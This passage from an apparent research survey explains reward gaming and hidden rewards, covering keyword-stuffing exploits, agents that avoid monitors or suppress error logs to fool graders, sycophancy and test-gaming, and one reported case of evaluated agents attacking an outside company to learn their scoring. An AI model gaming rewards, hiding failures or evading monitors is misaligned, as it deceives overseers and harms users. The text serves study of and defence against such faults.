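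A model could exploit the evidence bonus by naming objects on the list, such as a knife, a table and a window, even if none of them affects its decision. If the list contains E items and the response mentions m of them, the bonus adds 0.75 × √(m/E) to the reward. With 16 items, mentioning one adds 0.19, four adds 0.38 and all sixteen adds 0.75. The penalty also does not apply to words from the list. A model may have to look at the image to name these objects, so this fault is different from ignoring the image.

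Yao and colleagues conclude that the keyword check created a new shortcut, in which the model stuffs its responses with object names. Their evidence is indirect. The increases in the table are only 2.2 to 3.4 points on a test of 320 cases, so any one of them could be due to chance, although all four are in the same direction. For the smallest model, the increase was larger (from 30.6% to 36.7%) on a test that included ambiguous requests. But the judge's criteria for hacking mostly cover needless refusals and generic answers, and the reported rates do not show evidence hacking separately.

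The penalty for unlisted words may have caused some of the damage instead. If half the meaningful words in a helpful answer appear in neither the list nor the reference, the answer loses 0.8, which is more than the largest possible evidence bonus. A model could avoid the penalty by saying less or copying the expected vocabulary.

For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language model that judged whether the image supported the response. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the opposite results to the reliability of the check, but the task changed too. The same model judged responses during chart training and later counted the hacking, so the trained model may have learned what that judge accepts. A better test of their explanation would be to train on the refusal task with the vision-language judge and ask people to rate the results.

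## Systems whose chosen observations become their training data or their grades

In the experiments with search agents and image models, researchers picked the training questions and scored the answers, so what a model chose to look at did not affect what they asked it next. Some systems instead choose their own training data, because they learn only from what they find and look only where they expect to find something.

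### Patrols that learn from their own discoveries

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where officers should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *reported incidents*, which residents report whether or not an officer is nearby, from *discovered incidents*, which officers come across on patrol. A burglary victim usually calls the police, but the buyer and seller in a drug deal don't, so records of drug crime depend heavily on where officers go.

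PredPol, the best-known program of this kind, borrows its model from earthquake aftershocks. It predicts the rate of crime in area r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is the area's background rate, the sum runs over past incidents at times tᵢ, θ sets how many further crimes each incident is expected to set off, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. The model takes in nothing except recorded incidents. As Ensign and colleagues point out, it therefore predicts where the police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

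To study the feedback, the paper replaces the software with a much simpler rule. In the model, a police force has one officer and two areas, A and B, and keeps an urn with one coloured ball for each recorded incident.

1. Each morning the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
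3. If the officer finds one, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

The urn's contents therefore represent both the police force's belief about where crime happens and its policy for choosing where to look. Ensign and colleagues treat patrolling in proportion to crime as the true objective, so an area with 60% of the crime should get 60% of the visits.

Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. A's share of patrols then settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share averages 60% and usually ends up between 50% and 70%. More patrolling does not correct the imbalance, because officers who visit A more often also find more crime there.

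If the rates differ at all, the proof gives a more extreme result. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B tends to 100%, although the correct share is 52.4%. The proof does not establish how long this takes. The table shows the model's average behaviour, ignoring chance, with one visit a day and 50 recorded incidents in each area at the start.

| Years | Incidents recorded in A | Incidents recorded in B | Patrols sent to B (%) |
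|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 4.5 | 130 | 143 | 52.4 |
| 27 | 500 | 629 | 55.7 |
| 330 | 5,000 | 7,924 | 61.3 |
| 3,850 | 50,000 | 99,763 | 66.6 |

The patrols reach the correct split after four and a half years and then drift past it, but they take thousands of years to become badly lopsided. For areas this similar, the result for equal rates better predicts what a police force would see, because chance and old records would outweigh the drift for decades. The drift is faster if the rates differ more, if officers find several incidents a day, or if the software discards old incidents.

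Neither the urn nor PredPol has a reward, so this is not strictly reward gaming. But if a city rewarded its patrol policy for the number of crimes discovered, sending every patrol to B would earn the highest reward, with 0.110 discoveries a day against 0.105 for the correct split. That policy would never visit A, so the reward as written would conflict with the goal of proportional patrolling.

### Adding reports and correcting the records

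Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas every day. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported incidents a weight w_r, which add up to 1, and assume that both kinds occur at the true crime rates λ_A and λ_B. The long-run share x of patrols that go to A then solves

w_d(λ_B − λ_A)x² − [w_d(λ_B − λ_A) + w_r(λ_A + λ_B)]x + w_rλ_A = 0.

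With equal weights and rates of 10% and 11%, this simplifies to x² − 22x + 10 = 0, which gives A 46.4% of the patrols and B 53.6%. The error in B's share is 1.2 percentage points. In this example, reports remove nearly all of the feedback, though Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports cannot remove it entirely.

The error grows with the difference between areas. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations using data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Police records contained 609 incidents in the most heavily recorded area and 7 in an area picked at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, so the first area should have received 61.0% of the patrols. When the simulated urn used only discovered incidents, it sent nearly all patrols to that area within 1,000 days.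 With equal weights on reports and discoveries, the formula gives that area 65.9%.

In the proposed correction, the force draws a second ball after the officer finds a crime, and records the crime only if that ball has the other area's colour. Suppose the force spends 90 days out of 100 in A and 10 in B, and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. The officer finds nine crimes in A and one in B. The force keeps about a tenth of the crimes from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves an average of 0.9 from each area. This crudely corrects for unequal chances of observation, but it discards more than eight of the ten records, and it cannot work once patrols stop visiting B altogether, because B then produces no records.

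Because the correction changes only the input records, a police force could apply it without access to the software. Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's model for a simulated year, 300 times. Without the correction, its predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right split. The corrected predictions were still noisy but centred roughly on that split. This result depends on officers and residents recording crime at the true rate in every area. If people in one area distrust the police and report half as many crimes, the corrected system will learn the lower figure. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is uneven, and warn that the correction might fail when it is.

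### Evidence from real cities

The Oakland results are simulations, with crimes generated from estimates of drug use, so they do not establish that a feedback loop occurred in any city. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, provides field evidence on a related question. It analyses a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where patrols followed the algorithm on some days and crime analysts' maps on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The result is reassuring about how the algorithm compares with the analysts, but the analysts also worked from police records. Since nobody measured crime in places without patrols, the trial could not reveal an error that both methods shared.

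For air pollution, an independent measurement does exist. Under the US Clean Air Act, an area whose monitors record too much pollution faces stricter regulation, and state and local agencies choose many of the monitoring sites. In *Do Regulators Strategically Avoid Pollution Hotspots when Siting Monitors?*, economists Corbett Grainger, Andrew Schreiber and Wonjun Chang compared those sites with satellite-based pollution estimates. They found evidence that local regulators tended to avoid hotspots when placing new monitors. Satellite data could reveal this because the regulators did not choose where the satellites measured. People, not learned policies, chose the monitoring sites, so the study is not evidence of what reinforcement learning would do. It is still a close real-world parallel to the monitor that checks only machine A, because every instrument can work correctly while the official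 average comes out too low.

### Agents that choose whether to see their reward

The patrols and the pollution agencies choose which facts get recorded. A learning agent can make a similar choice about its own reward, for instance if a person must be in the room to give the reward.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no negative feedback, and the floor may dry before the owner returns, but the spill is still undesirable. A robot that treated missing feedback as approval could learn to work where nobody is watching, or even to damage the sensors.

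Their formalism therefore separates the task from the *monitor*, the process that determines whether the agent sees its reward. At each step the agent takes one action in the environment and one that affects the monitor. The environment always generates a reward rᴱ, but the agent sees either that number or a blank. The monitor also gives a reward rᴹ, which is often negative. The agent's objective is to maximise the discounted sum of rᴱ + rᴹ, including any rᴱ it doesn't see. Unlike a POMDP, which usually hides the state and shows the reward, this model can hide the reward.

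In the simplest version, the agent loses 0.2 points when it asks to see its reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) used this monitor for a simulated robot that waters plants. The table shows what the robot would record for three actions if it counted every reward it didn't see as zero.

| Action | True reward | Recorded if it asks | Recorded if it doesn't ask |
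|---|---|---|---|
| Water a dry plant | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Water a wet plant | −1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Spill water on the floor | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

If missing rewards count as zero, the robot has a reason to ask for monitoring when it does well and avoid it when it does badly. It would also keep asking forever, because watering without monitoring would appear to earn nothing. The true reward for watering a dry plant is 1 if the robot doesn't ask and 0.8 if it does, so a robot that has learned the task should stop asking.

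Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three ways of handling the blanks, with ten training runs for each. The robot that counted them as zero kept asking to be monitored at every step. Going by the table, it should have asked only when watering, so something else in the training must have contributed. A second robot discarded every step with a blank reward, and learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. The third trained a separate network on the rewards it had seen and used that network's predictions to fill in the blanks. It soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible total. The first two gave up reward for observations they no longer needed. The researchers don't report whether these two robots also hid their mistakes.

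### When paying to look seems like a mistake

An agent that fills in missing rewards must first accept a penalty to see some of them. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) explains why optimism, a standard method of exploration, can fail here. An optimistic agent assumes that anything it has not tried is very good, so it tries it and revises the estimate. This works only if trying something reveals its value.

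Suppose a corridor has a coin worth 0.1 nearby and a coin worth 1 at the far end, and observing a reward deducts 0.2 from the agent's return. An optimistic agent initially estimates that each coin is worth 1, so it takes the near coin, which is closer, and skips the observation to avoid the deduction. It learns nothing about the coin's value and does the same in every later episode. Observing the near coin's reward once would reveal that it is worth only 0.1 and send the agent to the far coin. That would deduct 0.2 once and add 0.9 to the return in every later episode, before accounting for the longer walk. The agent never observes the reward because each single observation looks like a loss, which makes this a failure to gather information rather than reward gaming.

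To fix this, Parisi and colleagues use counts instead of estimated reward to guide exploration. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and targets the least-tried combination next. If it has tried that combination N times by step t, it goes there when (log t) / N exceeds a threshold, and otherwise does what currently seems best. Since the logarithm grows slowly, exploration becomes rarer over time. The agent can always tell whether it has reached its target, so blank rewards don't interfere with learning how to get there.

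Parisi and colleagues tested their method in small simulated worlds with several monitors, over 100 runs each. Some monitors penalized each request, some needed a button press, and one hid half of all non-zero rewards at random. Only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every world and monitor. Hiding rewards at random misled the optimistic agent even though the agent could not choose what it saw. Their method needs a count for every combination of state and action, which is impractical in large worlds such as the watering task, with its more than 10²¹ states.

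An earlier study had asked how long an agent should go on paying. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented in 2016, consider a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and pays c each time it looks at the result. Over n rounds, it tries to minimise

E[Σₜ(μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)],

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward received, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent looks and 0 if it doesn't. The best strategy is to look for some number of rounds and then stop for good. If looking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile in the next round either, when the agent knows no more and has less time left to use what it learns.

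When an agent incurs a penalty for each observation, its worst-case losses over n rounds grow in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For a million rounds, that means 10,000 instead of 1,000, leaving aside constant factors. An ordinary agent loses little by trying two nearly equal options for a long time, but this agent incurs the full penalty every time it compares them.

An agent can also stop observing too soon if it values observations one at a time. After ten observations of each of two options, one more will rarely change which seems better, so its immediate value is close to zero, even though twenty more might reverse the ranking. Krueger and colleagues therefore have the agent estimate how many more observations it would take to change which option it prefers, and continue only while their total cost is below a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In simulations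 with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better across different observation costs.

Krueger and colleagues also point out that observing some rewards has no value. A chess player starts every game from the same position, so learning the reward for being there cannot improve any decision. In a simulated world with many unavoidable states, methods that estimated the value of each observation did better than methods that observed equally often everywhere. In another world, the methods that estimated value observed too often and did worse. The experiments were small, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

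### Rewards that no one can ever see

In the settings described so far, an agent willing to accept the penalty for asking could eventually see every reward. The guarantees that the agent converges to the best policy depend on this, and on a monitor that shows either the true reward or nothing. But if a home has no sensors in the cellar, the agent can never see the reward for what happens there, however often it asks.

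*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never managed to see. Given a choice between visible gold and a hidden outcome that could be a snake or a larger treasure, the agent takes the gold. It may miss the treasure, but it has no reason to prefer places where nobody can see what it does.

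Applied too early, the same caution would stop the agent from looking at all. The method therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent seeks high reward and a slowly growing number in which it tries to observe rewards it has not yet seen. In the latter, it keeps an upper estimate of the chance that one more attempt will succeed. After n failures, the estimate is

1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets the required confidence. If β is 3, the estimate is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up.

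In one test, a grid world contained a treasure worth 1 and some cells with a penalty of 10 that the agent could never see. To see the other rewards, the agent had to use a monitor that subtracted 0.2 from its reward at each step it was on. The new method learned to switch the monitor off, avoid the hidden penalties and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed a reward only one time in twenty. The count-based method of Parisi and colleagues kept visiting the penalty cells because nothing corrected its random initial estimates for them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that starting that method with pessimistic estimates would also have solved this problem in the long run. Across 48 benchmarks, the new method did better in 43 and about equally well in five.

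They also prove a limit on how many steps the agent spends far from the best cautious policy. The limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. A monitor that works one time in a hundred can therefore require a hundred times as many steps as one that always works. The agent must also know the worst possible reward in advance. If the designer sets that value too high, the agent may treat the unseen places as acceptable.

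Neural networks offer another way to handle unseen rewards, because they can apply what they learned in one place to another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried this in a room where the watering robot saw its rewards only in the left half. It learned to water the plants in both halves about equally well. They then added cacti to the right half, with an unseen penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although its input represented the two differently.

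They measure such mistakes by dividing the network's squared error on unseen rewards by its squared error on seen ones. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and over two billion with them. The second ratio is so large because the error on seen rewards was close to zero. Mistaking a penalty of 1 for a reward of 1 is a squared error of only 4. It matters more that near-perfect accuracy on the seen rewards did not reveal the mistake on the unseen ones.

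The more cautious robots used 500 reward networks trained from different starting points. They repeatedly sampled ten of these and improved their policies against either the five that predicted the lowest total reward or only the lowest one. The networks tend to agree about familiar plants and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so this discourages the robots from acting on a guess. The ordinary robot watered one new type of plant, found only in the unmonitored half, about four times per episode. The cautious robots watered it less than once per episode and still watered the familiar plants. Cacti grew in both halves in this test, so it does not show whether caution would have prevented the original mistake. The method also depends on the networks disagreeing, so if all 500 made the same wrong guess about cacti, it would not stop the robots from watering them.

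### Policies that change what they will see later

The monitor in these models stands between the agent and a task with fixed rules. A deployed system can also change the people or things it later observes, which makes its future data easier or harder to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in a system's inputs that the system causes.

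A news service scored on how often it correctly predicts a reader's next click might start out right 70% of the time. If it then shows mostly sensational stories, readers with broader tastes may leave, and it might be right 90% of the time about those who stay. Its score would rise even though it had lost many of its original readers and become no better at predicting their clicks.

A learner trained only to predict the next click has no direct incentive to drive readers away, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike show that the training procedure can introduce one. In *meta-learning*, an outer process adjusts or selects learners by how well they do over a longer period. That process can favour a learner whose earlier choices made its later task easier, even if nobody intended to reward this.

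Their basic test offers a choice between a gain now and a larger gain later. A learner meant to maximize only its immediate reward should take the gain now. Some meta-learners chose the later gain, and so did some agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method, even though those agents were set to give future rewards no weight. The learners passed the test when the researchers regularly moved them between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. The researchers also found meta-learners that improved their scores by changing the users in a toy model of content recommendation. This is evidence that the incentive can affect training, but not that any real recommender has changed its users in this way.

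### Graders who see only part of what happened

An agent can also gather information about how it is graded. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had attacked an outside company during an evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when an agent influences what its grader sees. They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. Lang and colleagues assume that these people see only part of what the agent did, whereas most analyses assume that they see all of it. The people form a belief about what they didn't see, and judge the agent by the result they believe it achieved.

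Suppose an agent can try to install a program that its user would like but doesn't need. A successful installation is worth 5 points to the user, a failed one is worth −8 because it damages other files, and leaving the program alone is worth 0. If the attempt succeeds 60% of the time, it is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.2 on average, so the agent should leave the program alone. Now suppose that the grader sees only a log and the agent can suppress error messages. If the grader scores an empty log as no attempt, hidden failures score 0 and the attempt scores 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average. Training on these grades would favour trying the installation and hiding failures, which is worse for the user than doing nothing.

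Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent leads the grader to overrate its performance. They also define *overjustification*, in which an agent gives up real value to make its good work visible, for instance by producing a long log that the user would be better off without. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback must produce one or both of these faults. The proofs assume that training finds the policy with the highest believed value and that the graders' beliefs don't adapt to the agent's tricks. A grader who knew that this agent suppressed errors would treat an empty log as a likely failure, so hiding errors would help the agent less or not at all.

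A designer who knows exactly what the graders can see, and how they reason about what they can't, can sometimes infer the graders' values from their choices. Lang and colleagues prove that in other cases no amount of feedback is enough, because two different sets of values would lead the graders to make the same choices. In the installation example, if every failure produced an empty log and the graders always read it as "did not try", they would give the same feedback whether the user lost 8 points or 800 from a failure.

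## Testing a reward before a policy is trained on it

A designer can find many faults in a reward without training anything. In a simulator, the designer knows the true state and can score any policy, including one written by hand, on both the proxy reward and the true objective. These tests can show that a reward is unsafe, but they can almost never prove it safe for every policy.

### Why almost no proxy is safe for every policy

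Skalse and colleagues proved this limit for worlds with finitely many states and actions, where each step's reward depends only on the current state and action. They call a reward trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set earns the same amount. If the set contains a policy and every policy made by slightly changing its action probabilities, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies in the same order.

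The set of all policies that may act at random meets this condition. Two narrower sets that might seem safer also meet it: policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, and policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state.

The household robot's proxy, which rewarded only the attic and bedroom, was unhackable when the robot either cleaned a room or left it alone. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 point under the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns only 0.5 under the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

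A simple version of the argument works for policies that toss a coin once to pick another policy and then stick with it. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its proxy reward on the horizontal axis and its true objective on the vertical axis. Tossing a coin between two policies gives, on average, a result on the straight line between their points, so three policies that don't lie on one line give a whole triangle of attainable results. From any point inside the triangle, a small move right and down leads to a higher proxy reward and a worse true objective. The proxy is safe only if all the points lie on one line that doesn't slope downwards. This version doesn't need a finite number of states, so it also covers a sensing policy with infinitely many possible beliefs.

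Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable even though it ranks the policies differently. But small changes to the true reward can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the owner values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy worth 1 for each room is unhackable among deterministic policies. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen (2 against 1), while the owner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5).

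Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent gaming by limiting either the possible policies or the amount of optimisation. Auditors therefore have to ask which policies training could reach and how much accuracy they would lose. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals that barely change the true reward and giving more weight to those that are more likely to arise in training, but they leave both ideas for future work.

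### Scripted observers

A designer can start with bad behaviour that is easy to write down.

1. Define the true objective as a number that the simulator can calculate from the true state and the system's estimates.
2. Script observers that never look, always look at one source, look at the noisiest source, look at the most predictable source, or look and ignore what they see. Add a few sensible observers for comparison.
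3. Run every script and record both scores.
4. Flag each pair of scripts that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders. Also note pairs that the proxy scores equally although one is much less accurate.

Suppose the designer of the two-machine monitor rewards it for detecting changes, giving 1 point whenever a reading differs from the previous reading of the same machine. This seems reasonable, since the monitor's purpose is to notice changes. The chance that a reading earns the point is the chance that the machine's previous reading is now wrong. The table gives long-run averages per step. With only two machines, some of the scripts are the same.

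| Scripted observer | Changes detected | Wrong estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 1.000 |
| Always check A (most predictable) | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Always check B (noisiest) | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Check B nine times in ten, A once | 0.291 | 0.073 |
| Same checks, but ignore the readings | 0.291 | 1.000 |

If a policy checks B nine times and A once in every ten steps, the check of A is worth 0.09. The next check of B is worth 0.42 because B has gone unread for two steps, and the other eight checks of B are worth 0.30 each. The total is 2.91 changes in ten steps.

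Four of the fifteen pairs are in opposite orders. Always checking B earns more than either sensible schedule but produces about seven times as many wrong estimates as the better one. Information gain also ranked it above those two schedules. The observer that ignores its readings earns more than alternating or always checking A, although both are more accurate. It also earns exactly as much as the observer that makes the same checks and uses the readings, so this reward gives a system no incentive to learn to use them.

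The simulation has to be long enough to detect small differences between schedules. Always checking B earns only 0.009 more per step than checking it nine times in ten. With 10,000 steps for each schedule, the standard error of that difference is about 0.006, so chance could reverse the order of the two schedules. With 100,000 steps, the standard error falls to about 0.002.

After flagging a script, the designer should test variations of it, because the best policy under the proxy may be one that nobody scripted. Skipping one check of B loses 0.30, but the next check of B earns 0.42 instead of 0.30, so the net loss is 0.18. If the monitor has not read A for 62 steps, checking A instead has a 36% chance of detecting a change, which more than makes up for that loss. Checking A once in 62 steps earns 0.303, slightly more than never checking it, and leaves about 0.22 wrong estimates. A well-trained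 policy might therefore make about three times as many errors as the best schedule in the table, rather than seven times as many.

The test also depends on the simulator. Suppose the designer knows only the average rate of change and gives both machines a 0.155 probability of changing at each step. Alternating then detects 0.262 changes per step and leaves an average of 0.155 estimates wrong. Checking B nine times in ten detects 0.199 and leaves 0.358 wrong, and always checking B detects 0.155 and leaves 0.500 wrong. The proxy therefore ranks the three schedules correctly. The mismatch comes from the difference between the machines, so it doesn't appear in a simulator where they are identical. The designer should therefore repeat the test with sources that differ as much as the real ones might.

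A single scripted policy that never looks would have exposed the flaw in S1-VL's first reward, which gave full tool-use marks to a model that never cropped the image. *RubricRobustness* applies a similar idea to AI systems that grade written answers against lists of criteria. It takes answers that a grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. A sound grader should then lower its scores. Designers could test a sensing reward the same way, by deleting or contradicting readings and checking that the reward falls.

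### Evaluator stress tests

Scripts cover only the faults that a designer thinks of, so some researchers have tried to automate part of the search. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, test whether a judge's score depends on an answer's content or only on its format. They make five format changes, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five content changes, such as paraphrasing. If F is the average fall in score after the format changes and C the average fall after the content changes, the test statistic is

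G = F / (F + C + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A value above a threshold, about 0.6 in their experiments, suggests gaming.

In one of their examples, F is 0.08 and C is 0.15, so G is 0.35 and the answer passes. In another, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, because the judge preferred the answer after its content had changed. G is then 1.63, although Akter and colleagues say it always lies between 0 and 1. A negative C can also hide gaming. If F were 0.10 and C were −0.12, G would be about −5 and the answer would pass, even though its score depended on its format rather than its content.

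The complete system also tracks how well the judge agrees with people and checks the answer's reasoning. On 1,200 examples labelled by people, 74.2% of the examples it flagged were gaming (precision), and it flagged 78.6% of the gaming examples (recall). About 17% of the examples involved gaming. At that rate, in 1,000 examples the system would catch about 134 of 171 gaming cases and wrongly flag about 47 others. In a separate comparison, removing the stress test lowered the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, so the stress test helps, but much of the system's performance comes from the other parts.

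The stress test alone caught only 12% to 18% of answers with confident falsehoods, excessive agreement or invented citations, because these flaws remain when the format changes. Tracking the judge's agreement with people caught 67% to 71%, but it requires people to keep rating answers. Akter and colleagues also limit their claims to judges that stay fixed during training.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is harder to interpret. Akter and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments. The first version of the work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gave the same figures for a combination of six detectors, none of which was a stress test. Some of those detectors directly compared the proxy with the true objective. The figures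 therefore provide little evidence that stress tests work outside language models.

To adapt the test to a sensing reward, a designer would need one change that affects the reward but not accuracy, and another that affects accuracy but not the observing activity. For the monitor that always checks B, slowing B to A's rate of change lowers the reward from 0.300 to 0.010, while the number of wrong estimates stays at 0.500. Scrambling the monitor's estimates does not change the reward. F is therefore 0.29, C is zero and G is close to 1.

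But the schedule that checks B nine times in ten also has a G close to 1. Slowing B lowers the schedule's reward from 0.291 to 0.019, and scrambling the estimates has no effect here either. The test identifies a reward that doesn't depend on accuracy, but it can't distinguish the good schedule from the bad one. Akter and colleagues also include observation noise among the features to alter in reinforcement learning. But noise often determines which source a sensing policy should check, so altering it may change a good policy's reward as much as a bad one's.

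### Training an opponent to find exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a reward and another to detect the exploits. The reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and they keep that network fixed.

The exploiting model, called the Hacker, is a language model trained to maximise

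R + λ log A − βD.

R is the reward model's score, and A is the detecting model's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good. D measures how far the Hacker has drifted from its original behaviour, and λ and β set the weights. The Hacker does best when an answer scores highly and escapes detection.

The detecting model, called the Auditor, is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity rather than the answer itself. It is trained on answers that people preferred and on suspicious answers from the Hacker. An answer is suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer but the reward model's internal activity on it differs in an unusual way from its activity on the rejected answer. As the Hacker finds new ways to evade the Auditor, the researchers keep some of the Hacker's old answers in the training data so that the Auditor can still detect earlier exploits.

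Ordinary training then uses R × Aᵞ as the reward, where A is the Auditor's probability. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave average scores of 0.91 to genuine answers and 0.89 to exploits, so its score barely distinguished them. The Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. If γ is 2, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with 0.21 keeps 4%.

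The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. For the column "Retrained reward model", Beigi and colleagues added the Hacker's exploits to the reward model's training data and then trained the language model without the Auditor.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate when a user disagrees (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
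| Average answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding answers that game the tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |

The Auditor reduced all three problems more than retraining the reward model did. The helpfulness score was slightly lower, at 78.6 instead of 79.2, and the share of held-out coding problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. But the rate of gaming in coding was still nearly five times as high as before reinforcement learning.

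The Auditor also generalised unevenly. Beigi and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when the Auditor was trained on coding exploits and tested on another kind, or the reverse. A Hacker that explores only some kinds of exploit may therefore leave the Auditor worse at detecting the rest.

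A formula that counts detected changes has no internal activity for this Auditor to read. A version for sensing rewards could instead read the log of checks and estimates, and learn from a simulator which logs came from inaccurate policies. Searching for exploits would be simpler than with language models, because the simulator can calculate the true error. The Hacker could earn a reward for finding policies with both high proxy scores and many wrong estimates. For the two machines, it should find an observer missing from the table that always checks B and ignores the readings. This observer earns 0.300 and is wrong about both machines half the time.

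### Measuring over-optimisation

These searches look for the worst behaviour that a reward allows, but training may stop before reaching it. In 2022 Pan and colleagues described capability thresholds, beyond which agents abruptly begin to exploit a reward that had worked acceptably for weaker agents. A reward that passes a test with a small model can therefore fail with a larger one or after longer training.

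The two-machine monitor shows a gradual version of the problem. Suppose its policy has one adjustable number, the probability q of checking A at each step, and otherwise it checks B. Averaged over time, the number of changes it detects per step is

0.3(1 − q)/(1 − 0.4q) + 0.01q/(0.02 + 0.98q),

and the number of wrong estimates is

0.3q/(1 − 0.4q) + 0.01(1 − q)/(0.02 + 0.98q).

Training starts with q at 0.5 and moves it in whichever direction raises the proxy.

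| Probability of checking A | Changes detected | Wrong estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 0.30 | 0.248 | 0.125 |
| 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.099 |
| 0.05 | 0.298 | 0.153 |
| 0.013 | 0.302 | 0.305 |

The number of wrong estimates halves and then triples, while the proxy rises throughout. A designer who checked accuracy only early in training would have good reason to trust the reward. But greater capability doesn't always make the outcome worse. A policy that can time its checks and reads A every 62 steps earns slightly more than the last policy in the table and makes fewer errors.

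In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measure this kind of decline by the *normalised drop height*. They rescale the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then compare the final score with the highest score reached as optimisation increased. Among policies of the kind in the table, the worst makes 0.500 wrong estimates per step and the best makes 0.099. The final policy scores about 0.49 on this scale, so training has lost about half of the possible range.

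Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds, including grids and randomly generated environments. For each true reward, they made a series of proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of a second, random reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Real designers don't create proxies by mixing in random rewards, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how often they choose bad ones. A sensing reward, for example, can have a systematic fault, such as giving a higher value to observing sources that change quickly.

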